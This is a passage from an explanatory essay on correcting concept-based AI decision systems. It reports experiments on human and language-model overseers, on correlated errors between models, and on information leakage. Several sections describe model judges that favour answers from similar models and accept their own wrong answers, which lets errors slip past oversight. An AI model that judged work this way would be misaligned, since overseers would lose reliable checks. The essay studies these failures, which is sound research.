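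Guaranteeing an error rate also reduces the share of decisions the system may make. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* cites a benchmark in which Jev could make 52.8% of the decisions about what a user wanted with a guaranteed error rate of 5%. In Verne's vendor test, about 58% to 60% of the banking messages could be handled without a person at a 95% target. Halving the human work is still a large saving, but it is far below the Sudoku figures.

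The reliability promised by a confidence threshold also does not reliably hold when the inputs change. Brom and Weigang set a 95% threshold for Jev on requests in English and applied it to the same kind of request in 51 other languages and regional variants. Jev met the promised level in eight of them. Ordinary typing errors were enough to make it fall short when the threshold had been set on clean text. Reliability can also change over time. The calibration error of one security model, cited in the Laya recipe, rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its cases changed. Brom and Weigang found that when a model was getting worse, rechecking the threshold in every period kept it at the promised level more often.

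At the refund shop, a clerk should therefore regularly answer all four questions on a random sample of claims, including those the system would have decided alone. If she sees only the claims the system defers, she will never find its confident mistakes. For example, she may know from the supplier that a batch of kettles has weak bases, but the system can be 97% sure that the customers broke them. She will see those claims only if they are in the random sample.

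## Do a language model's mistakes fall where correction matters most?

Suppose the refund shop tests a clerk and a language model on old claims, and each gets 80% of them right. The language model costs much less, so supporters of automation would let it replace the clerk. Supporters of human correction would reply that the two aren't interchangeable, because they may get different claims wrong.

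Let *r* be the share of cases in which the answer to a question decides the outcome, so that changing the answer would change the decision. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the answerer gets that question wrong, and *o* the share in which the overseer does. If the overseer replaces every answer to the question, the wrong decisions it causes fall from a share *re* of all cases to a share *ro*. The gain from correcting the question is therefore about

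*r*(*e* − *o*).

Suppose a list has five questions, one of them hard. The answerer gets the hard question wrong half the time, and that question decides 20% of cases. It gets each of the other four wrong 5% of the time, and each of those decides 5% of cases. Two overseers are each wrong on 20% of answers overall. The even overseer is wrong 20% of the time on every question, while the uneven overseer is wrong 50% of the time on the hard question and 12.5% of the time on each of the others.

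| Gain in accuracy (points) | Hard question | Each easy question | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even overseer | 0.20 × (50 − 20) = +6 | 0.05 × (5 − 20) = −0.75 | +3 |
| Uneven overseer | 0.20 × (50 − 50) = 0 | 0.05 × (5 − 12.5) = −0.375 | −1.5 |
| Perfect overseer | 0.20 × (50 − 0) = +10 | 0.05 × (5 − 0) = +0.25 | +11 |

The uneven overseer is more accurate than the even one on four questions out of five, yet it makes the system worse. Both overseers lower accuracy on the easy questions, where the answerer is more accurate than either of them. If they corrected only the hard question, the even overseer would add six points and the uneven one would add nothing.

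The formula assumes that the rule gives the right decision when all the answers are right, and that two wrong answers never combine to change a decision or cancel each other out. It also assumes that mistakes are as common in cases where the answer to a question determines the decision as in other cases, and that the overseer replaces every answer. An overseer who sees only doubtful answers probably faces harder cases, so her error rate may be higher than on a general test.

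### Three correctors for the same robots

The robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues can be used to check this arithmetic because the researchers set the rule for classifying the robots themselves. The robots, called Glorps and Drents, come from earlier psychology research on how explanations help people discover patterns. Each feature adds or subtracts points, and a robot with more than 16.5 points is almost always a Glorp.

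| Feature | Points | Share of robots whose type it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pointy feet | +8 | 47% |
| Closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears | +6 each | 28% each |
| Knees | −3 | 16% |
| Elbows | −2 | 16% |

The last column follows from the points if every combination of features is equally common. Elbows affect the type, but the system has no question about them.

Of the seven features the system asks about, knees decide the type least often. But the answerer did no better than chance on knees, so its answers about them needed correcting most often. By the formula, correcting those answers perfectly should add about 0.16 × 50, or 8 points. In the experiment, correcting every uncertain answer perfectly added 7.5 points. A question can have a small weight in the rule and still account for nearly all of an overseer's benefit.

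Skirzyński and colleagues compared three sources of corrections: the true answers, a simulated expert that gave the right answer 80% of the time on every question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that answered each question from a picture of the robot. Gemini was also right about 80% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on the question about knees, which implies about 85% on the other six questions.

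They tried these correctors on two lists of questions. The full list had the seven questions described above. The incomplete list imitated what annotators might write after seeing a limited sample of robots. It replaced the question about pointy feet with six questions about particular kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had feet of some other kind.

| Accuracy (%) | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All uncertain answers |
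|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, true answers | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Full list, simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Full list, language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Incomplete list, true answers | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Incomplete list, simulated expert | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Incomplete list, language model | 77.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.3 |

With the full list, the language model's corrections made the system slightly worse. The simulated expert helped most when it could make only one correction, usually to the question about the knees. The formula predicts a gain of about 0.16 × (50 − 20), or nearly 5 points, for an expert who corrects only that question, and the actual gain was 4.1 points. Further corrections lowered accuracy again, probably because the expert was replacing answers the system already had right. Allowing a fallible overseer, human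 or not, to make more corrections may therefore not help, which is a reason to check before doing so.

Skirzyński and colleagues report that, overall, the expert recovered 42% of the gain available from perfect corrections and the language model recovered 11%, but they do not show how they calculated these shares. Averaging the gains in their tables over both lists and all three budgets gives about 45% and 15%, so by either calculation the expert recovered three to four times as much as the language model. The language model's results differed greatly between the lists. On the full list, it lost 0.8 points on average, while perfect corrections gained 7.4. On the incomplete list, it gained 2.9 of a possible 6.9 points, or about 42%. The 11% figure is therefore an average of a small loss and a moderate gain, and a poor forecast for any particular system.

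The researchers also tried three newer designs, whose rule can use information from the picture beyond the listed answers. On the full list, the language model's corrections lowered the accuracy of all three, by 2 to 5 points on average. The simulated expert's corrections also lowered the accuracy of two of them, so part of the drop in accuracy for those two came from how they handle corrections.

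### Swapping the answers about knees

To test whether the question about knees explained the difference between the correctors, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers to that question alone. They kept everything else the same, including which robots and questions received corrections. These are the results for the full list.

| Accuracy (%) | Up to one | Up to three | All uncertain answers |
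|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Language model | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Simulated expert with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0 | 83.6 | 84.0 |

Exchanging the two correctors' answers on one question gave each almost exactly the other's original accuracy. Exchanging their answers on any other single question changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. This is strong evidence that the language model's failure on that one question caused its poor results on the full list, since an overall weakness would have remained after the exchange.

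The evidence from the incomplete list is weaker. With one correction per robot, swapping the correctors' answers on knees again reversed their ranking. With up to three, the expert lost 0.9 points when given the language model's answers on knees, but the language model gained only 0.1 when given the expert's. When the correctors replaced all the uncertain answers, they were only 0.2 points apart before the swap, so there was almost no gap to explain.

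### When one type is rare

In many applications, the cases that matter most are rare, as with a disease that few patients have. Skirzyński and colleagues imitated this with a second rule that makes a robot a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. Drents then make up 12.5% of the robots, so a system that called every robot a Glorp would be right 87.5% of the time.

With the right questions but no corrections, the system was right 83.9% of the time. Correcting all the uncertain answers raised that to 97.3% when the corrections were perfect and to 90.6% when they came from the simulated expert. With the language model's corrections, it was right 87.5% of the time, the same as if it had called everything a Glorp.

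Accuracy alone cannot show whether the system found half the Drents or none, because it would be 87.5% in both cases. If the system had the right answers about the mouth and feet but guessed about the knees, it would find half the Drents and mislabel the same number of Glorps as Drents. Finding half rather than none would matter a great deal to a hospital screening patients for a disease.

### How much the robots say about real work

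The experiment compares an even pattern of mistakes with an uneven one, rather than people with language models, because the expert was simulated and set to be right about knees 80% of the time. Real people may do badly on the same questions as a model, particularly when the difficulty comes from the picture. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), which collected people's graded judgements about features of birds, treats uncertain and mistaken human corrections as a normal part of using such systems. The swap showed that most of the expert's advantage on the full list would disappear if she also had to guess about the knees.

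The language model was also a small one from 2025, and one of the much stronger models now available might recognise the knees. The experiment used only simple drawings. It shows that a total score can hide a serious failure on one question, but it doesn't estimate how often today's models have such failures.

Tests on real skin images suggest that a model's accuracy can vary widely from one feature to another. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports how well several models identified nine features of skin lesions. In one of two setups, a GPT model scored 0.87 out of 1 on symmetry but only 0.26 on streaks. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, scored 0.70 and 0.05. Recognising streaks takes training, unlike judging symmetry, and clinicians use streaks as a sign of melanoma, so a hospital would particularly want an overseer to check for them. The researchers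 attribute part of the gap between models to how they phrased the questions, so better prompts might help.

Wrong answers can also do damage during training. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that when systems were trained on partly wrong answers, a small group of questions lost far more accuracy than average and accounted for most of the decline in the systems' decisions. If a language model supplies the training answers, the questions it answers badly may be the same ones it later gets wrong as overseer. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that on some tasks models' answers differed considerably from experts' annotations.

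### Comparisons with real people

Direct comparisons of how well people and language models correct answers are hard to find. The closest study compares how they choose which questions a system should stop using. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six computer science graduate students look through the questions a system had learned to use and mark any that should not count. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, did the same job. In one task, the system had to tell water birds from land birds, but most of the water birds in the training photographs were on water, so it had learned to look for beaches and lakes. In the other, it had to tell cats from dogs, and the indoor or outdoor setting was misleading in the same way.

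Removing the marked questions was not enough, partly because other questions carried the same information. After ordinary retraining on the birds, questions about water and bamboo replaced those about lakes and forests. Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore gives less weight to training pictures that show a bird against its usual background. It also blends images of the unwanted features into some of those pictures, then refits the rule. The researchers measured accuracy on the group the system handled worst, where a group is a combination such as water birds on land.

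| Accuracy on the worst group (%) | Birds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Students' choices, removal only | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, removal only | 2.5 | 79.6 |
| Students' choices, CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 |

With CBDebug, the language model's choices worked about as well as the students'. The differences in the last two rows are well within the variation between runs, which was about 16 points for the students' choices on the birds. The students were also not bird experts, and the model's instructions nearly supplied the answer by defining an unwanted question as one about anything other than a physical attribute of the object.

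A more serious problem is that the final accuracy may be a poor measure of the quality of the choices. Pairs of students who reviewed the same system agreed on only about half of the written questions, and the language model removed more questions than they did. If such different choices all lead to similar results, the retraining may account for most of the final accuracy. Language models are also good at judging what words mean, which is enough to decide whether "beach" is a feature of a bird, but not whether the robot in a blurred photograph has knees.

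*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares how well people and models find flaws that researchers had planted in chains of reasoning: missing premises, contradictions and invented facts. Missing premises were the hardest for both to detect, so a human reviewer won't necessarily catch what a model misses.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Language models may also share blind spots. A shop that gets its answers from GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service might well choose a larger OpenAI model as overseer. The two could fail on the same questions, as the answerer and the overseer did with the knees. The gain formula already covers that, because *o* is then high where *e* is high. The models could also fail on the same cases within a question, and the effect of that is less obvious.

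Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake about a claim. In the notation used here, for a yes/no question, it is

P(both wrong) = *eo* + ρ√(*e*(1 − *e*)) √(*o*(1 − *o*)),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, ρ is 0, and the chance that both are wrong is the product of the error rates. Suppose the answerer gets the shop's question about who caused the damage wrong in 30% of cases and the overseer gets it wrong in 20%.

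| Share of all cases | Both wrong | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 6.0% | 24.0% | 14.0% |
| ρ = 0.26 | 10.8% | 19.2% | 9.2% |
| ρ = 0.36 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 7.4% |
| ρ = 0.36, overseer wrong in only 10% | 7.9% | 22.1% | 2.1% |

In the first three rows, the overseer improves the answers by ten points, however correlated its mistakes are with the answerer's. An overseer more similar to the answerer corrects fewer wrong answers, but it also spoils fewer right ones. So if the overseer overwrites the answerer, the improvement depends only on their error rates, not on whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

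Shared mistakes become a problem when people treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose the shop passes an answer to the clerk only when the two models disagree. If the clerk settled every disagreement correctly, the remaining errors would be the ones both models made. These would be 6% of cases if the models' mistakes were independent, and more than twice as many if the correlation were 0.36. Shared mistakes are therefore a bigger problem when the models and the clerk divide the work than when correction is fully automatic, because the clerk never sees the mistakes both models make.

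Buying the overseer from another company may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. For this comparison they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answers. With one kind of probe, choosing a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered a great deal, but family was a poor guide to which models to pair. The table above shows that reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps less than halving the overseer's error rate.

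A similar overseer may also be too generous. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, with more than two options, distinguishes between different wrong answers.

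Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, where the researchers could check the answers, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. These correlations do not prove that similarity caused the generous marks.

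They also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both studies tested models that are now old and relied largely on multiple-choice tests. But if the trend has continued, a stronger overseer will make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them will match the mistakes of a strong model whose answers it checks.

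Adding more overseers does less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated judges are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

The nine judges in that study had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items; if their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but voting could not identify which model was right, and models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

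The system's confidence may not reveal shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult questions and found some wrong answers that both gave with high confidence. The sample was too small to show that this overlap was more than chance.

### Models that check their own work

The overseer most similar to the answering model is another copy of it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers controlled for each model's general leniency and each mistake's plausibility. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same leniency towards models of the same family. It also found that strong reasoning models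 gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker of another family. This result is more favourable to mixing families than Gorbett and colleagues' result, but the tasks differ. In the 2025 study the checker read a full solution, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same short claims separately.

A stronger answerer is also harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checkers with 15 answerers. Weak answerers often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to spot, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked each other's mathematics. All three caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, more easily than those of the other two, though Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step it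 checked as correct. Stronger models have since replaced all three, but the problem may remain, because a better answerer makes fewer but more convincing mistakes. An overseer may therefore err much less often on ordinary cases than on the cases the answerer gets wrong.

Self-checking can still be worthwhile if the second look differs from the first. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, lists several ways a model can catch its own mistakes. The model can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, focus on one claim at a time, look up a source the first attempt missed, or follow a checklist based on past failures. At the refund shop, an overseer built on the same model as the answerer could look up the kettle's batch number in the supplier's notices and find the fault the customer's message does not mention. But better evidence does not always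 help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite saw the robots in pictures 224 pixels across, compared with 32 for the answerer, and still did no better than chance on the knees.

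## Does correction help when the questions were generated automatically?

Correcting an answer can make a decision worse even when the correction is right. This happens when the decision rule has learned to use information in the answerer's scores that a plain yes or no does not contain. The risk is greatest when a machine wrote the questions or supplied the answers used in training. The risk is the same whether the corrections come from experts or a language model.

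### Leakage

In the earlier example of leakage, a bird with a blue breast scored 0.20 on the question about a grey breast. Suppose the system has to tell that species from one with a red breast, which scores 0.05. The true answer is no for both species, so the question shouldn't help to distinguish them. But a rule fitted to these scores will use 0.20 to identify the blue species, and it will be right every time. If an overseer then looks at a blue bird and enters a firm no, the score drops to 0 and no longer identifies the species. Her answer is correct and agrees with the system's, since 0.20 already meant no, but the decision may change from right to wrong.

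Leakage arises because training rewards correct decisions, and a score between 0 and 1 can encode more than one fact. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A system recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using questions such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no question covers. In training, the system may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for the tumour's appearance. A clinician who corrects that score will then unknowingly change what the system has recorded about the spread.

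### Corrections to automated question lists

Skirzyński and colleagues tested correction on their robots with three automated lists of twelve questions each. The first kept the questions from the incomplete list, but the image-and-text model CLIP supplied the training answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions for the second. The third consisted of single words that CLIP had ranked. The three correctors were the same as before. The changes below are averages over budgets that allowed one correction, three corrections, or correction of every uncertain answer.

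| Question list | Accuracy with no corrections (%) | Change with true answers (points) | Change with simulated expert | Change with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete list, true answers in training | 77.6 | +6.9 | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Same questions, CLIP's answers in training | 71.9 | −14.7 | −17.5 | −15.7 |
| Questions written by a language model | 72.7 | −7.7 | −14.2 | −26.6 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | −4.8 | −10.0 | −18.0 |

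The first two rows contain the same questions, so bad wording cannot explain the difference between them. When CLIP supplied the training answers, even perfect corrections made the results worse.

The language model's corrections reduced accuracy most on the list of questions that another language model had written. When it corrected every uncertain answer, accuracy fell to 41.1%, though guessing would give 50% because the two types of robot are equally common. A result below chance means that the corrections systematically pushed the rule toward the wrong answer. Perhaps the rule had learned which type of robot CLIP's scores for each question tended to go with, while the language model answered the questions literally, so its corrections had a different meaning from the scores they replaced.

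### Feeding the system its own answers

A correction replaces a graded score with a firm yes or no, and it may also change the answer. To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment with the system's own answers as the corrections. For example, they entered no for a score of 0.20 and yes for a score of 0.70. No answer changed, and the procedure selected the same robots and questions as before, so any loss of accuracy had to come from discarding the scores. The figures here cover only the robots that received corrections.

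| Change in accuracy (points) | System's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Incomplete list | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Incomplete list with CLIP's answers in training | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Questions written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

On the first two lists, the researchers had fitted the rule to plain yes-or-no answers, so entering the system's own answers made no difference, while entering the true answers helped a great deal. On the automated lists, entering the true answers made the results worse, and entering the system's own answers caused most or all of the same harm. This is good evidence that the rule depended on leakage.

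The figures in the last two rows are identical, which suggests that the reference answers for those lists hardly differed from the system's own. If so, "perfect" correction had almost nothing to correct, and its result reflects only the harm from losing the scores. The further losses under the expert and the language model would then come from the answers they changed.

The test is easy to repeat because it requires past cases with known outcomes, but not correct answers to the questions. If accuracy falls when a team feeds its system the system's own answers, the team knows that every correction will also cause that loss, whoever makes it.

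### Systems whose rule sees more than the answers

Correction had very different effects on the three newer designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tried. It barely changed the accuracy of the concept embedding model, which represents each question with a list of numbers instead of a single score. On the three automated lists, this model's accuracy was about 84% to 85% before correction, and no corrector moved the average by more than 0.2 points.

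Under this design, an overseer can do little harm because she can influence few decisions, which also limits how much she can help. The procedure corrects a robot only if a different answer would probably change the decision, and only about 5% of robots met that condition. On those robots, true answers still lowered accuracy by one to four points.

The second design, an energy-based model, decides directly from the picture until somebody corrects an answer, and from the answers after that. On the questions written by a language model, it was right 84.5% of the time without corrections but 67.6% of the time after at most one true correction per robot, because that correction made it stop using the picture. The third design, a probabilistic model, lost between 3.5 and 6.2 points on average under true corrections. Without corrections, all three designs were more accurate than the standard system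 on the automatically generated questions, so a buyer who compared only uncorrected accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Skin lesions and birds

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the comparison on two sets of real photographs. One, Derm7pt, contains images of skin lesions for which clinicians recorded seven features used in diagnosing melanoma. The researchers trained one system on the clinicians' answers about these features and another on CLIP's, then corrected both with the true answers.

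| Accuracy on Derm7pt (%) | No corrections | Up to one | Up to two | Up to five | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' answers in training | 69.0 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| CLIP's answers in training | 69.7 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 68.8 |

The two systems perform equally well before correction and differ only after it. A doctor with time for one or two corrections would make the second system seven to ten points worse. If she corrected everything, its performance would return to roughly where it started.

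The second collection was the familiar bird collection, reduced to 25 species. Correcting every answer raised the score of the system trained on human answers from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the automated system's score from 84.8% to 44.5%. The size of these changes is uncertain because they come from a single training run. The human-trained system started low partly because the researchers used the annotators' raw answers for each photograph, without the cleaning that other studies apply. With up to ten corrections per photograph, neither system's score changed by more than about four points.

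The automated system without corrections was 14 points more accurate than the human-trained system with all of them. For someone who wants only the species, the best choice in that experiment was the uncorrected automated list. On the robots, the lists with human answers were more accurate even before correction. So automated questions can predict well, but we can't tell from their accuracy whether an overseer's corrections would improve the predictions.

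### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For question *k*, let *g*ₖ be the system's score, *c*ₖ the true answer and *y* the right decision. Their main measure is

leakageₖ = max{0, [*I*(*g*ₖ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ₖ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)},

where *I* is mutual information and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone looks at the case. In the bird example, with the two species equally common, *H*(*y*) is one bit. The true answer is always no, so it provides zero bits, while the score settles the species and provides the whole bit. The leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure does the same for pairs of questions and shows how far the score for one gives away the answer to another.

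Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal leakage. On one artificial task, Parisini and colleagues trained two systems that each answered more than 99% of the questions correctly and made about 99% of the decisions correctly. When every answer was corrected, the system that used probabilities decided as well as a rule fitted to true answers could, while the one that used unbounded scores fell 30 points short. Unbounded scores left more room for hidden information. Across eight test settings, the correlation between the leakage measure and this shortfall ranged from 0.49, on real skin lesions, to 0.84. The measure is therefore useful for comparing designs, but the correlation is too weak to predict what a correction will do in a particular system.

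According to Parisini and colleagues, poor results under correction are a sure sign of leakage, but good results do not rule it out. A low leakage score can also mislead. When Skirzyński and colleagues applied the measure to the designs trained on the incomplete list, the energy-based model scored almost zero. That model bases its uncorrected decisions on the picture, so the extra information never passes through the scores being measured. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another information-based measure and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

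*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It starts with the system's accuracy and subtracts the best accuracy anyone could reach using only the true answers. Any surplus must come from something other than those answers. This method works only if someone knows the best possible accuracy.

Machine labelling does not always produce leakage. Debole and colleagues tested for leakage by checking whether a system's scores for the least relevant questions predicted the decision better than the true answers did. On drawings of coloured shapes, leakage was 0.64 and 0.81 out of 1 for two systems that relied on CLIP, compared with 0.18 for one trained on true answers. On the birds, it was lower for the CLIP systems, at 0.01 for both and 0.10 for the other. Yet the CLIP systems' answers about the birds were far less accurate. One of them still named the species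 nearly as well as the system trained on human answers, so its rule had evidently adapted to scores that did not measure what the questions were about. Corrections can hurt such a system too, because true answers are unfamiliar inputs to its rule.

The machine's answers varied just as much in quality. On the birds, the best of three models agreed closely with people. About 97% of the features it reported were right, and it found 90% of the features present. On the coloured shapes, CLIP scored about 30% on both measures. These models are small and old by now, and stronger ones may label better.

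### When the needed question is missing

Leakage happens partly because the list of questions is incomplete. Hidden clues do little to improve the rule's decisions if the list covers everything that matters, but they are the only way to reach the right decision if it doesn't.

The incomplete robot list shows how much a gap in the questions can lower accuracy when there is no leakage to make up for it. For the 40% of test robots whose kind of foot was not on the list, the true answer to all six questions about feet was no. With every answer correct, the system was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. With the full list, which included a direct question about whether the feet were pointed, the figures for the same two groups were 91% and 93%.

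The corrections had already reached the highest accuracy these questions allow, so a better overseer could not have raised the 77%. Under the points that the researchers assigned, someone who knows everything on the list but cannot tell pointed feet from flat ones can be right about at most 77% of robots. Two robots that differ only in their feet get identical answers, so a rule has to treat them the same. The only fix is to revise the questions, as it was for the refund shop's clearance stock.

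The newer designs could in principle have detected the shape of the feet from the picture, but none of them beat the ordinary neural network's 88%, even with perfect corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues examined the concept embedding model's internal numbers to see why. A simple classifier trained on these numbers for robots with the new kinds of feet identified the shape 99% of the time. The same kind of classifier trained on the familiar robots was right between 30% and 90% of the time on the new ones. The model's internal numbers therefore contained the information, but in a form that classifiers trained on the old feet could not use reliably.

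BC-LLM, which proposes questions and tests them on outcomes, might find the general question about pointed feet, because one question that can replace six narrow ones has an advantage when the list is short. That would be its only advantage on past cases, since the narrow questions predict equally well for the six kinds of foot in the training sample.

The test on outcomes also keeps questions that the machine can already answer, although an overseer's corrections help most with the ones it can't. In the earlier experiment with the constrained rule, ignoring the robots' knees raised accuracy before correction but removed most of the benefit of correcting. An automatic procedure that scores questions using the machine's own answers would probably drop questions about the knees too, because the machine could only guess the answers.

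### Plain answers and what they cost

The most direct remedy for leakage is to give the rule only yes-or-no answers. Parisini and colleagues found that systems built this way, with the rule fitted separately to true answers, had leakage scores close to zero on every dataset they tested. BC-LLM comes close to this design because its language model nearly always returns a plain yes or no. The poor results on automatically generated lists come from systems that used CLIP's graded scores, so they should not count as direct evidence against BC-LLM.

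The refund shop is safe from leakage for a similar reason. It turns each probability into an answer before awarding points, and a person chose the points. Leakage becomes possible when a developer instead fits a rule to the raw probabilities from a decision model such as Jev. That developer should run the own-answers test before paying anyone to make corrections.

Rounding answers to a plain yes or no usually lowers accuracy before correction. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that systems that did this started with far lower accuracy than its own system and improved much more slowly over the first few corrections, though they did well once an overseer had corrected most answers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such rounding as an improvised way of limiting information. The 2026 paper limits information by degrees, penalising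 scores during training for carrying more than the answers need. On the bird data, this reduced leakage, and accuracy then rose steadily with each group of corrected answers.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces scores with text. A classifier reads a written description of the image, and an overseer makes corrections by adding words to the description. Adding one typical feature of the true category raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the categories that the system most often got wrong. However, the experimenters chose that feature using the true category, which a real overseer would not know.

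### Training a system to accept corrections

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the goal should be "benign" leakage, which corrections do not disturb, rather than no leakage. Real lists of questions are nearly always incomplete, so a system without leakage will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. For leakage to be benign, the hidden part of the system must hold whatever the questions miss, and the information that belongs to a question must be in the part that a correction replaces.

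Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a training penalty for wrong decisions made with every answer set to its true value, so the system learns to use corrected answers. The test used the birds with only 22 questions and gave the system 500 extra hidden numbers, which left ample room for leakage. Before any correction, the system named the right species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a system without leakage, and its accuracy still rose as answers were corrected. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted questions matched those of the system without leakage, compared with 2.0 when the penalty was left out.

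This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always ruins correction. But the penalty covers only the case in which every answer is right, and few overseers will check 22 answers, let alone 312. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only some of the answers are corrected. They prove that the two conditions can hold almost exactly while a correction still raises the average error by an arbitrarily large amount.

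This could happen if the hidden part has learned to flag photographs on which the answerer tends to be wrong, and the rule reverses the answer whenever a photograph is flagged. Without correction, this works well. But if an overseer corrects the answer, the photograph is still flagged, so the rule reverses the correct answer.

Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 sets of 50 questions about the birds and corrected the answers one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 answers slightly reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders had at least one point where the error was higher than with no corrections. The more a set of questions left out, the more common such points were.

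They addressed this by adding a second penalty. In training, the program picks a random set of corrected answers, corrects one more, and penalises the system if its error goes up. This reduced the share of correction orders with a harmful step to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm by 93%. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. An overseer still has about an even chance of increasing the error at some point, though the remaining harm is very small. The training also used random orders, whereas a real overseer starts with the answers that look most doubtful or most important.

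Both penalties require true answers for the training cases, which automated labelling was meant to make unnecessary. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs them only for a small validation set. It adjusts an already trained neural network to increase its "intervenability", defined as its average error without corrections minus its average error with them. The method also worked when CLIP supplied the answers for the validation set, but in that test CLIP supplied the corrections too. The result therefore shows that a system can learn to use a machine's answers as corrections. It doesn't show whether a person who disagreed with CLIP could correct the system.

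### A small number of expert answers

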